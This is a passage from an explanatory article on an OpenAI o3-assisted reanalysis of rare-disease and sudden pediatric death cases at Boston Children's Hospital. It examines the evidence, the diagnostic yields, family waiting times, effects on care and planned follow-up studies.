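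If she is right about the paper's date, the main clue to *S1PR1* had been in print for about 25 years. Brownstein thought that she or a motivated colleague could have found it with unlimited time. By contrast, no one could have made the *RNU4-2* diagnosis in 2017 by reading the literature.

#### The proposed chain

Losing 11 amino acids means losing 33 letters, a multiple of three, so there is no frameshift, but the receptor is missing a piece. The receptor is on the surface of cells and picks up chemical signals. Immune cells use it to find their way around the body.

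According to OpenAI, the model's argument was that the deletion could change the receptor's shape and signaling, so that pigment cells would make less pigment and immune cells would stay in the skin longer. The second effect fits what researchers know about ordinary vitiligo. The Vitiligo Research Foundation's *The Immunology Of Vitiligo For Clinicians* (2026) describes long-lived immune cells that settle in the skin and can bring the disease back quickly, often in the same places, after treatment stops.

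A weaker receptor could have two opposite effects, though. Immune cells use this receptor to leave tissues, so weakening it could leave them stranded in the skin, which was the model's hypothesis. But they also need it to leave the lymph nodes, so fewer of them might reach the skin. The multiple sclerosis drug fingolimod works largely by removing the receptor from immune cells, which traps them in the lymph nodes. Only an experiment can show which effect would be stronger.

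The chain also explains only the vitiligo. A role in the heart and lung problems is plausible, because mice without the receptor die before birth with badly formed blood vessels, but OpenAI describes no argument from the model about those symptoms.

#### Why it was not a diagnosis

Nobody has established that variants in *S1PR1* cause this combination of problems, so the deletion would normally remain of uncertain significance under the ACMG/AMP rules. OpenAI says the idea needs more experimental validation.

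Vitiligo is also unlikely to have a single cause. Monarch Initiative's *Vitiligo* links its inheritance to about 50 places in the genome, each of which affects the risk. Between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100 people have vitiligo, so a patient with a rare heart defect could easily have it by coincidence.

A convincing explanation is weak evidence here because the team asked the model for one. The biomedical literature is so large that a thorough search could probably connect many genes to many symptoms. Brownstein said the team is investigating many more leads like this one. She naturally chose a promising one to describe, and nobody has published how many of the others have failed.

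#### What would confirm it

Each link in the chain needs its own test. These are the obvious ones, though the team has not said which it is running.

| Claim | Possible test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The deletion causes disease | Check both parents and large population databases; look for unrelated patients with similar variants and symptoms | Healthy people often have the same deletion |
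| It changes the receptor | Put the normal and shortened versions into cultured cells and compare their signaling | Both versions work equally well |
| It reduces pigment | Make the deletion in pigment cells, then repair it | The amount of pigment stays the same |
| It keeps immune cells in the skin | Breed mice with the deletion and track their immune cells | The cells leave the skin as usual |
| It also affects the heart and lungs | Examine the same mice before and after birth | Their hearts and blood vessels are normal |

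Checking the parents would be the easiest first step. The team may already know whether the deletion is de novo, but OpenAI does not say. Finding the same deletion in a healthy parent would make the idea much less likely, though some people carry a harmful variant without becoming ill. Finding unrelated patients with damaging *S1PR1* variants and the same unusual mix of symptoms would help most.

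Brownstein discovered that the scientist who first cloned the gene works in the building next to hers. She emailed him, and he asked whether she could come by at four o'clock. They are now working on the case together, and she told Spichak that she hopes it could lead to a new treatment if the deletion proves to be the cause. Even then, a drug that corrected this patient's receptor might do little for most people with vitiligo, whose receptors are presumably normal. Researchers would first have to show that the same pathway matters in the common form of the disease.

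## Two children who had died suddenly

The largest group in the study was 200 children who had died suddenly, and physicians confirmed a diagnosis for two of them. Neither OpenAI nor the study's abstract in Najeeb's post names the gene or condition in either case. The children's ages are not public. Either diagnosis could be one of the seven rediscoveries.

Both children had a pathogenic or likely pathogenic variant, which the study required for a diagnosis. But this does not prove that the variants caused their deaths, because a child can have a genetic disease and die of something else.

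### What the term covers

Researchers at Boston Children's use "sudden unexpected death in pediatrics" (SUDP) as an umbrella term for deaths that doctors usually label by age. Sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS) is an unexplained death before the first birthday, and sudden unexplained death in childhood (SUDC) is an unexplained death after it. Officials certify some similar infant deaths as accidental suffocation or undetermined. Wojcik, Poduri and colleagues argue in *The fundamental need for unifying phenotypes in sudden unexpected pediatric deaths* (2023) that the evidence behind these different certificates is often much the same.

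Most children who die suddenly are infants, and SIDS is most common between two and four months of age. *The impact of damaging epilepsy and cardiac genetic variant burden* (Puckelwartz, Pesce and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 120 infants die suddenly for every 100,000 live births in the United States, compared with 1.9 of every 100,000 children aged 1 to 17. *Genetic Underpinnings of Sudden Unexplained Death in Childhood* (McSalley, Ganesan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 400 Americans aged 1 to 18 die each year without an identified cause.

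An investigation normally includes an autopsy, an examination of the place where the child died, and tests for drugs and infections. The Netherlands has a national procedure that adds blood chemistry tests, a whole-body scan and a review of the medical history. A panel of specialists then discusses the case. *Genetic evaluation of sudden unexpected death in infants and children* (Pries, van der Crabben and colleagues, 2025) reports that the procedure finds a cause in more than 70% of cases.

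Even the Dutch procedure does not routinely include genetic testing. Wojcik and colleagues write that legally required autopsies mostly gather evidence about possible homicide or neglect and seldom include sequencing. The SUDC Foundation's *Why Genetic Testing Matters for Families Affected by Sudden Unexplained Death* describes a program in the United States that offers eligible families free testing.

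### Known genetic causes

Pries and colleagues studied 102 Dutch children who had genetic tests after they died. In 13 of them, a variant helped explain the death. Eight of these deaths involved the heart. *Genetic Determinants of Sudden Unexpected Death in Pediatrics* (Koh, Haghighi and colleagues, 2022), a larger Boston study, also found variants in epilepsy genes. The table gives examples from both studies.

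| Type of disease | How it can kill suddenly | Genes found in these children |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rhythm | Faulty electrical signals stop the heart from pumping, often without leaving anything for an autopsy to find | *SCN5A*, *KCNQ1* |
| Heart muscle | Thickened, weak or scarred muscle pumps badly or sets off a dangerous rhythm | *MYBPC3*, *TNNI3*, *PLN* |
| Epilepsy | A seizure, often during sleep, disrupts breathing or the heartbeat | *SCN1A*, *DEPDC5*, *GABRG2* |
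| Metabolism | The body cannot use fat properly for energy, so blood sugar can fall too low during an illness or a long gap between meals | *SLC25A20*, *HMGCL* |

A variant may be only part of the explanation for a sudden death. One Dutch teenager had both a viral infection of the heart muscle and an *SCN5A* variant, and the doctors concluded that the infection had triggered a fatal heart rhythm. Without the infection, the teenager might have lived for years with no sign of a problem.

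A harmful variant can also be irrelevant to the death. Pries and colleagues found a pathogenic or likely pathogenic variant in 24 of the 102 children, but in 11 of them the variant did not help explain the death. They had originally accepted an uncertain variant as part of the explanation for another child's death, but later evidence made that unlikely.

### What the Boston group had already found

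Koh and colleagues sequenced the exomes of 352 children, and specialists reviewed autopsy reports, medical records and family histories. For every child, the team checked 294 genes with a plausible link to sudden death. It also searched the whole exome for the 73 children whose parents' DNA was available. The senior researcher was Richard Goldstein, who directs Robert's Program, the Boston Children's service for families after a sudden death.

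| Search | Children | Pathogenic or likely pathogenic | Uncertain, but probably harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 294 selected genes | 352 | 12 | 17 |
| Whole exome, with both parents | 73 of the 352 | 4 more | 4 more |
| Total | 352 | 16 (4.5%) | 21 (6.0%) |

The published yield of 37 children, or 11%, is the sum of the two right-hand columns. The o3 study did not count uncertain variants, so 4.5% is the fairer figure to compare with its 1%. The search with parents' DNA added eight findings among only 73 children.

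As a group, the children were more likely than controls to have rare, damaging variants in the selected genes (odds ratio 2.94). This suggests that genes contributed to more deaths than the 16 clearest cases, but the group comparison cannot identify which other children were affected.

Some of the children had shown signs of a problem before they died. Boston Children's Hospital reports in *Sudden, unexplained child deaths often have a genetic cause* that some children with variants in epilepsy genes had experienced seizures during a fever. Such seizures are common in young children, so on their own they would not have worried a doctor. Two other children had an undiagnosed genetic syndrome that explained their physical features.

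Many of the 200 children in the o3 study probably came from the same collection. Catherine Brownstein worked on both studies, and SUDP is the Boston program's own term. If so, the model was mostly searching cases that Koh and colleagues had been unable to solve. Later evidence may also have moved one of their 21 uncertain variants into a higher class, making it one of the two new diagnoses.

The Boston group had also searched for missing and duplicated DNA. In *Copy Number Variation and Structural Genomic Findings in 116 Cases*, Brownstein, Douard and colleagues (2022) ran microarrays on 116 children who had already had exome sequencing. They found pathogenic deletions in five, but none of the associated diseases had a known link to sudden death. One girl lacked both copies of a gene that sperm need to swim, which is very unlikely to have harmed her. Two other infants were only carriers of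 recessive diseases.

The most plausible contributor was a deletion in *NRXN1*, a gene linked to autism and seizures, in a three-month-old girl. She had no history of seizures, but her brain had changes that pathologists also see in people with epilepsy.

### Why the yield was only 2 in 200

Many sudden deaths may have no single-gene cause. The leading theory of SIDS is that a baby dies when a hidden weakness coincides with a vulnerable stage of development and an outside stress, such as too little oxygen. The weakness doesn't have to be a damaged gene. In up to 40% of SIDS cases, researchers have found abnormalities in the brainstem's serotonin system, which helps a sleeping baby wake up and breathe harder when carbon dioxide builds up. Nobody knows what causes most of these abnormalities.

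The outside stress often comes from the way a baby is sleeping. Lying face down is the best-known risk factor, and SIDS rates fell by nearly half around the time health campaigns began advising parents to put babies to sleep on their backs. Wojcik and colleagues point out that other infant deaths fell in the same period, so the campaigns may not explain the whole drop. They still consider sleep position and surroundings the most important risks that parents can change.

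The model also had less information in these cases. A baby who seemed healthy until the night they died may have had no symptoms to match to a gene, so the packet may have contained little more than the fact that the baby died suddenly.

Puckelwartz and colleagues faced the same difficulty with 211 sudden deaths from a US registry. They used an AI tool that ranks variants by how well they fit a patient's symptoms. Because they lacked detailed clinical records, they gave it general terms such as "sudden death," "cardiac arrest" and "seizure." In a separate search of heart and epilepsy genes, they found a pathogenic or likely pathogenic variant in 11 people and thought it might explain the death in only three (1.4% of the 211). This was a first analysis of these genomes, and its yield was barely higher than Boston's.

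Even a promising variant is hard to confirm after a child has died. If the child had an uncertain variant in a heart-rhythm gene, a cardiologist can no longer record the heartbeat to look for the disease, and doctors cannot know whether it would have appeared later. A healthy parent with the same variant does not show that the variant is harmless, because many people with variants in these genes never become ill.

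Some of the relevant genes may still be unknown. Researchers usually link a gene to a disease by studying living patients, so they could easily miss one whose only effect is an early death.

Missing genetic data from relatives may have lowered the yield further. OpenAI does not say how many of these 200 cases included both parents' data, and Koh and colleagues had parents' DNA for only about a fifth of their children. In the microarray study, some cases came from the San Diego medical examiner under a California law on SIDS research, without the individual consent that parents in Robert's Program gave. If the 200 included such cases, the team might have found a convincing variant but had no way to return the result, so it could not have counted as a diagnosis. Kotta, Torchio and colleagues (2023) argue in *Cardiac Genetic Investigation of Sudden Infant and Early Childhood Death* that researchers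 can no longer justify keeping these cases anonymous, because testing relatives helps to establish or rule out a diagnosis.

The only close comparison is *Re-analysis of whole-exome sequencing data uncovers novel diagnostic variants* (Salfati, Spencer and colleagues, 2019), which re-examined 50 sudden deaths in people under 45. The first analysis had solved five cases, and the second solved one of the remaining 45, a person with a variant in the heart-muscle gene *MYL2*. With so few solved cases, the difference between one in 45 and two in 200 could easily be chance.

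### What a diagnosis after death can do

No public account describes what happened to the two Boston families afterwards, including whether doctors tested any siblings or parents. Research on other families shows what a diagnosis can make possible.

The first benefit is an explanation. Parents often blame themselves, according to Boston Children's Hospital, and investigators may have treated them as possible suspects. Goldstein said families come to his program believing that a SIDS label means doctors "don't know anything and there's nothing to do." Some doctors worry about telling parents that their child had a condition nobody could have prevented or treated. Wojcik and colleagues reply that these parents already live with not knowing.

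An inherited cause may also put relatives at risk. The best recent figures on testing relatives come from an English program that Wade, Sandford and colleagues (2026) describe in *Prospective use of genomics in the evaluation of sudden cardiac death*. The program covered 107 people aged 1 to 60 whose deaths appeared to be caused by inherited heart disease or remained unexplained after an autopsy. Laboratories completed genetic tests on 89 of them and found a pathogenic or likely pathogenic variant in 15.

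Doctors then tested 85 relatives of those 15 people, and 40 (47%) had their family's variant. By the end of the program, cardiologists had examined 37 of the 40 and found heart disease in 21. The 45 relatives without the variant needed no further tests. In one family, 13 of 24 relatives had a variant that causes long QT syndrome, in which the heart takes too long to reset between beats. Doctors can treat it with beta-blockers, and patients can avoid medicines that make it worse.

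When there was no genetic answer, cardiologists had to examine the relatives without knowing which disease to look for. They found heart disease in 28 of 146 relatives (19%), so a checkup can help even if the genetic test finds nothing. The *2020 APHRS/HRS expert consensus statement on the investigation of decedents* recommends that parents, siblings and children in this position have a heart tracing, an ultrasound, an exercise test and 24-hour monitoring. Doctors often repeat the checks until about age 45, although the value of this is uncertain. If genetic testing gives a clear result, relatives who don't have the variant can avoid many of these visits.

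The English figures may not apply to the families of infants, because half of the people who died were 35 or older. Other studies give very different results. *Cardiogenetics, 25 years a growing subspecialism* reports that screening relatives produced a potential diagnosis in up to 70% of families when the person who died was 10 or younger. *Sudden cardiac arrest in infants and children* cites a study of unexplained cardiac deaths in which only 13% of the close relatives who attended follow-up received a definite diagnosis. These two figures can't be compared directly, because the first counts families with a potential diagnosis and the second counts individual relatives with a definite one. Both come from deaths that doctors suspected were cardiac, so screening relatives after a typical SIDS death probably leads to a diagnosis less often.

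Parents who want another child most need to know whether the child who died inherited the variant. Using parents' DNA, Koh and colleagues found four more pathogenic or likely pathogenic variants. All four were de novo (not inherited), so the risk to a later child in those families is low.

In at least five of the 13 Dutch children whose variants helped explain their deaths, both copies of a gene were damaged, so any later sibling would usually have a 25% risk of the same disease. Parents who know this can have an embryo, a pregnancy or a newborn tested. One of the five was an infant who had almost no T cells because both copies of *ADA* were damaged. Doctors can treat that disease with enzyme injections, a bone marrow transplant or gene therapy, and a sibling diagnosed at birth could start treatment before a serious infection.

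## How long families waited and what a diagnosis changed

Kyra Benton waited 18 or 19 years from her first symptoms to a diagnosis. She is the only one of the 18 patients whose wait is public. Neither the study's abstract in Najeeb's post nor OpenAI's account gives waiting times for the group. The researchers also did not measure whether the diagnoses changed anyone's care, so most of the evidence on waiting times and changes in care comes from other patients.

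### The length of the search

The age of the Manton Center's archive gives only a rough idea of how long families waited. Some of the data are 10 or 15 years old, so some of the 18 may have been on file that long. But some families may have searched for years before enrolling, and others may have enrolled recently. Seven of the 18 had already received a diagnosis elsewhere, so their search may have ended years before the team ran their data through the model. In the two cases of sudden death, the parents' wait began when their child died.

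Published averages for the time it takes to get a rare disease diagnosis range from about four to eight years. *A Revolution in Rare Disease* (Children's Hospital Association, 2025) gives an average of five years for children who are diagnosed, and Spichak gives almost five for rare diseases in general. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a range of four to eight years. Chris Nicholson of OpenAI, who moderated the panel, said six to seven.

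These figures probably differ because they cover different diseases and ages and measure the wait from different points. Benton, for example, waited 18 or 19 years from her first symptoms, but about 15 from her arrival at Boston Children's Hospital.

The averages also leave out everyone who is still waiting. The Children's Hospital Association estimates that two-thirds of children with a rare disease never get a diagnosis, so its five-year average covers only the other third. Reanalysis could therefore make a hospital seem slower as it works through its backlog. If 100 patients get a diagnosis after an average of five years, and the hospital then solves five old cases after 20 years each, the average wait rises to 5.7 years, although the new diagnoses haven't made anyone wait longer.

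Some waits are far longer than these averages. Catherine Brownstein said on the panel that the center once diagnosed a 91-year-old man whose family had had the condition for three generations. She did not link his case to the o3 study.

### Stav Rones's search

Stav Rones, the Manton Center participant who spoke before the panel, described his search in more detail, though nobody has said he is one of the 18. He grew up in the Boston area, playing baseball and basketball and rowing. As he became more competitive in his teens, he noticed pain and limited movement that other kids did not seem to have. During his search, he received a diagnosis that turned out to be wrong.

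It took at least three or four years to work out that the problem was neurological, and at least another five to establish that it was genetic. He still needed to have his genome sequenced and find out which disease he had. Faster reanalysis with a tool like the Boston workflow could have shortened only the last part of his search, because he had been searching for at least eight or nine years before there was any sequencing data to examine.

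Other efforts focus on the earlier years. Spichak describes ThinkRare, an algorithm at the Children's Hospital of Eastern Ontario that scans health records to find children who may need to see a rare disease specialist. It has led to 21 new diagnoses. Beggs wants doctors to sequence the genome early for anyone with an unexplained condition. He said the test costs less than $1,000, a fraction of the price of a typical MRI scan, but that insurers have been slow to pay for it.

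Rones is now a software engineer in Miami. Knowing the name of his condition helped him get in touch with other people who have it and avoid activities that could harm him. He said one of the biggest benefits was help with family planning, because he learned what the disease could mean for his children and how modern technology could help. According to Beggs, Rones can now connect with a company that is developing a drug specifically for his condition.

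### How often a diagnosis changes care

Researchers in Hong Kong and Indiana have counted how often a genetic diagnosis changes a patient's care. In Hong Kong, Mak, Leung and colleagues sequenced the exomes of 104 patients with a median age of about four and diagnosed 43 of them (*Exome sequencing for paediatric-onset diseases*, 2018). They then judged whether each diagnosis could guide care. Fung, Yu and colleagues followed 36 of the 43 for a median of 3.4 years and recorded what doctors had actually done (*A three-year follow-up study evaluating clinical utility of exome sequencing*, 2020).

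The Indiana patients are a closer match for the Boston cases. *The undiagnosed rare disease clinic program of Indiana University School of Medicine* (Liaqat, Hart and colleagues, 2026) covers the clinic's first 100 cases, none of which earlier genetic testing had solved. The team reanalyzed old data, sequenced some genomes for the first time, tested RNA and used an AI tool to rank variants. Like the Boston team, it counted a variant in an established disease gene as a diagnosis only if the variant was pathogenic or likely pathogenic.

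| Study | Diagnosed patients | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mak and colleagues, Hong Kong | 43 | Diagnoses that could guide care | 33 (77%) |
| Fung and colleagues, Hong Kong | 36 of the same 43 | Actual changes in care | 26 (72%) |
| Liaqat and colleagues, Indiana | 19 | Changes in medical management | 7 (37%) |

A diagnosis can change a patient's care without improving their health. Fung and colleagues found a better clinical outcome in only four of their 36 patients (11%). Most of the other changes were probably steps such as an extra scan or a visit to a specialist, which may or may not prevent harm later.

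In the first Hong Kong study, the most common possible change after a diagnosis was monitoring for complications, which was relevant to 53% of the diagnosed patients. Referral to a specialist was relevant to 44%, further tests to 37%, medication to 28%, lifestyle advice to 14% and surgery or other procedures to 7%. Only 13 of the 43 diagnoses had published management guidelines. For another 20, the doctors had to rely on individual case reports or on what researchers knew about the gene.

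The Indiana figure may be lower partly because Liaqat and colleagues seem to have counted changes more narrowly. Difficult cases also tend to involve less familiar diseases, and doctors have little experience with a condition that only a few dozen people in the world have. Several of the Indiana diagnoses became possible only after the team helped discover that the gene involved causes disease.

At the Indiana rate, the 11 new Boston diagnoses would have changed medical care for about four patients, or about three if both sudden deaths are among the 11. That rate comes from only 19 patients, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from one or two to seven. The other seven Boston patients may also have had their care changed, but that would be mostly due to the clinics that diagnosed them first.

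### What is known about the 18

Hardly any of the benefits that researchers describe in general have been publicly reported for the 18 patients.

| Possible benefit | What the public accounts report for the 18 |
|---|---|
| Treatment | No new treatment for anyone; no drug exists for Benton's disease |
| Prognosis | Benton's disease is too rare for a reliable forecast |
| Monitoring | Nothing, though guidelines recommend many checks for the patient with the 22q11.2 deletion |
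| Family planning and relatives | Nothing |
| Clinical trials | Nothing |
| School support and other services | Nothing |
| Closure and contact with other patients | Benton described both |

Some of these details may be missing for privacy reasons, since the accounts name only one patient, Benton. Other patients among the 18 could have started a new drug or joined a trial without anyone announcing it.

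### Treatment and clinical trials

Beggs told the panel that a diagnosis leads to a specific therapy for "a small subset of patients today." That fits the Hong Kong results, where better outcomes were uncommon but sometimes dramatic. One child had a congenital myasthenic syndrome, in which nerve signals do not reach the muscles properly. Doctors usually treat these syndromes with drugs that keep the chemical that carries the signals from breaking down, but such drugs work poorly in the child's genetic subtype. The diagnosis led the doctors to use salbutamol, a common asthma drug, and the child stopped having repeated chest infections and intensive care admissions.

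The other three patients benefited in different ways:

- An infant with Fanconi anemia, a bone marrow disease, received cord blood from a healthy, matching sibling and avoided lifelong transfusions.
- A child with Costello syndrome had heart checks that caught a potentially fatal thickening of the heart muscle early.
- A boy with dystonia, which causes uncontrolled muscle contractions, had electrodes implanted in his brain. His speech and his control of his head and legs improved.

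Fung and colleagues estimate that the changes saved at least US$19,497 a year in health care for the four patients together.

The Indiana clinic had a few similar cases. Doctors gave high-dose vitamin B2 to a girl with variants in *MBTPS1*, and her hair began to grow back and her skin improved. A 14-year-old with a disease of the bowel muscles received a bowel transplant after the diagnosis. These are individual cases with no comparison group, so it is hard to say how much the diagnosis contributed to each improvement. The evidence is strongest where a patient improved quickly after doctors switched to a treatment that fits the genetic cause.

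A genetic diagnosis can also make someone eligible for a trial. An Indiana teenager with achromatopsia, an inherited eye disease that causes color blindness and poor sight, qualified for a gene therapy trial because his diagnosis identified *CNGB3* as the faulty gene. Liaqat and colleagues do not report whether he took part or whether the therapy worked. For many very rare diseases, nobody is running a trial for the gene involved.

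### Monitoring and prognosis

Doctors sometimes find no problems when they do extra monitoring. Doctors in Indiana diagnosed a nine-month-old boy with a disorder caused by *BICRA*. Because some other children with the disorder had heart or kidney defects, the doctors did ultrasound scans of his heart and kidneys, which were normal. His treatment stayed the same, but his parents no longer had to worry about those defects.

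How much doctors can tell parents about a child's future depends heavily on how many patients with the same disease have already been studied. The boy in Hong Kong with dystonia had a variant in *KMT2B*, and published cases showed that people with this disease can live into adulthood. Parents whose child is one of the first ten known patients can expect to learn much less. The known patients may all be young, in which case nobody can tell the parents what the disease will be like at 40.

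Maya Chopra, a researcher at Boston Children's Hospital, says in the hospital's *Archive for rare disease* that a genetic result is "just the beginning of a new journey" for families. The o3 team told NBC News that a diagnosis is often only an early step toward finding a treatment.

### Family planning and relatives

The most common practical benefit of a diagnosis may be information for the rest of the family. Nine of the 19 Indiana diagnoses (47%) showed how the disease was inherited, and those families received counseling about the risk to other children. Seven patients had changes to their own care.

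One Indiana couple lost a newborn to a severe bone disease that left the baby's chest too small to breathe properly. Earlier sequencing had found only one damaged copy of the responsible gene, *DYNC2H1*. Reanalysis found a variant in the other copy, and tests on the baby's cells confirmed that it was harmful. The diagnosis came too late for the baby, but it allowed doctors to test the couple's second child after birth, and he did not have the disease.

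Fung and colleagues recorded six pregnancies in five families during follow-up. Parents chose prenatal testing in four of the pregnancies. One fetus had the disease, and that pregnancy ended in a termination. None of the parents used IVF with genetic testing of the embryos. Five families are too few to show much about what other parents would choose, but some of these parents did use the results.

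Sequencing can also reveal information about relatives that is unrelated to the child's illness. Beggs told the panel about a sick child whose mother, a nurse, had passed on a variant that raises the risk of breast cancer. The nurse's mother, sister and aunt had all had breast cancer, but no one in the family had realized that the cause was genetic.

### School, services and closure

A diagnosis can help a family get support even when it doesn't help treat the disease. ThinkRare flagged a Canadian boy named Antony, who was diagnosed at age 10 with Chung–Jansen syndrome, a very rare developmental condition. Tests showed that his brothers and mother had it too. Alexandre White-Brown, the genetic counselor who manages ThinkRare, told Spichak that the most important result for the family was access to school resources they could not get before.

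The Indiana teenager with achromatopsia later qualified for a state job-support program and for permission to drive with a small telescope attached to his glasses. Because another Indiana family's two-year-old daughter was growing so poorly, Child Protective Services had investigated whether she was malnourished. The clinic found a variant in *IGF1R*, a gene involved in growth, which showed that her small size was not caused by neglect. The finding also gave doctors a reason to consider growth hormone.

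Benton told Anthony that her diagnosis had brought her closure and contact with other people who have the disease. The 91-year-old man Brownstein remembered was also pleased to finally understand his family's condition, although he presumably had little to gain medically. Brownstein rarely meets the families, but she said the few meetings she has had were usually emotional.

Other people may react differently. Those who agree to give interviews or speak at an event are more likely to be glad of their diagnosis. One of the 43 patients diagnosed in Hong Kong refused to receive the result.

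### Whether the figures apply to old cases

The Hong Kong percentages are probably too high for an archive like the Manton Center's. They are based mostly on young children who had just had their first exome sequencing and were still seeing doctors at the hospital. Fung and colleagues also left out seven of the 43 diagnosed patients. Five had come only for a second opinion or a diagnosis, one had died before the diagnosis and one was the patient who refused the result. If none of the seven had a change in care, the rate would fall from 72% to 60%.

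The follow-up also covered only diagnoses from the first round of testing. When the team reanalyzed 46 unsolved cases, it made 12 new diagnoses but did not report how often those changed care. The team had invited all 61 undiagnosed patients to take part but could not reach 13 of them. Some of Boston's cases are much older. In the hospital's separate reanalysis program, more than half of the patients with a promising result needed a new clinician to take responsibility for it.

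Age at diagnosis also matters, because some treatments and checks help only if they are done early. The Hong Kong infant with Fanconi anemia had his transplant at 13 months, whereas Benton was diagnosed long after she started needing a ventilator. An adult who has lived with a disability for 20 years may already have found the right specialists by trial and error, so a diagnosis may change less.

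The Indiana patients had been tested before, but they were fairly young, with an average age of 8.3 years among those with a diagnosis or a possible one. They were in regular medical care, and the clinic invited them back after the diagnosis for counseling and advice. Nine families in the study had been searching for at least eight years, and six of them received a definite diagnosis. Liaqat and colleagues do not report how often care changed for those six, so the 37% rate is the best available guide to the Boston cases, but it could be too high.

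One boy in the Hong Kong study had developmental delay and epilepsy and later died after a high fever and organ failure. His first exome analysis did not identify a cause. The researchers reopened his case when a younger sibling developed similar symptoms, and found that both children had two damaged copies of the gene *PRF1*, a defect that causes the immune system to overreact dangerously. Routine reanalysis might have given the family a warning before the second child became ill, if the evidence on the variant was already available.

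### The planned follow-up

OpenAI says the next studies should be prospective, with researchers setting the rules in advance and then following patients as their cases are analyzed. It also says several hospitals should take part and compare reanalysis using a language model with standard practice. Researchers would measure the number of diagnoses, the time to a candidate, clinicians' work, false leads, cost and effects on care. Spichak reports that Boston Children's intends to measure most of these. Neither account gives a start date, a list of hospitals or a detailed design.

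Such a study would fill a large gap. Nguyen and colleagues reviewed 15 studies published up to February 2026 on language models that diagnose rare diseases. None had tested a model prospectively in patient care or measured outcomes such as time to diagnosis. The reviewers also worried that in 18 of the studies' 19 evaluations, the model might have seen the test cases during training. Testing on new patients would largely avoid that problem, because their diagnoses would not have been published yet.

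The study would have to be large. If conventional reanalysis solved 3% of old cases and reanalysis with a language model solved 5%, researchers who randomly assigned patients to one method or the other would need about 1,500 in each group, or 3,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Manton Center has only about 2,000 undiagnosed families, which is a good reason to involve other hospitals. Running both methods on every case would probably require fewer patients, as long as the reviewers for each method did not know what the other had found.

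Changes in care would be even harder to study. If 4.8% of cases were diagnosed, as in Boston, and 37% of those diagnoses changed care, as in Indiana, a study of 1,000 unsolved cases would find only about 18 patients whose care changed. Researchers would also need to follow those patients for several years, as the Hong Kong team did, to learn whether the changes improved their health.

The Indiana clinic spent about $1 million on its first 100 cases, or roughly $53,000 for each solved case, although some of that work also led to the discovery of new disease genes. A language model could reduce the time analysts spend searching, but a hospital that copied the method would still have to pay for expert review, laboratory confirmation and genetic counseling.

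The Manton Center is building a tool that other hospitals could use, with a grant from the OpenAI Foundation, the company's affiliated nonprofit. OpenAI describes it as a low-cost "copilot" for genetics that would not depend on one company's technology. Brownstein said on the panel that families currently have to come to the center for this kind of analysis, and that people should be able to get it without going to a major medical center. She wants clinicians to be able to upload their patients' data securely and run the analysis themselves.

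Suyash Shringarpure, the OpenAI geneticist, hopes future models will work from a patient's full medical record and genome file instead of a prepared packet, but he said the team had not tested this. OpenAI notes that newer models, including its life-sciences system GPT-Rosalind, would need their own evaluations. Any hospital that adopts the tool with a different model will therefore need to test it again, starting with cases whose diagnoses the hospital already knows.
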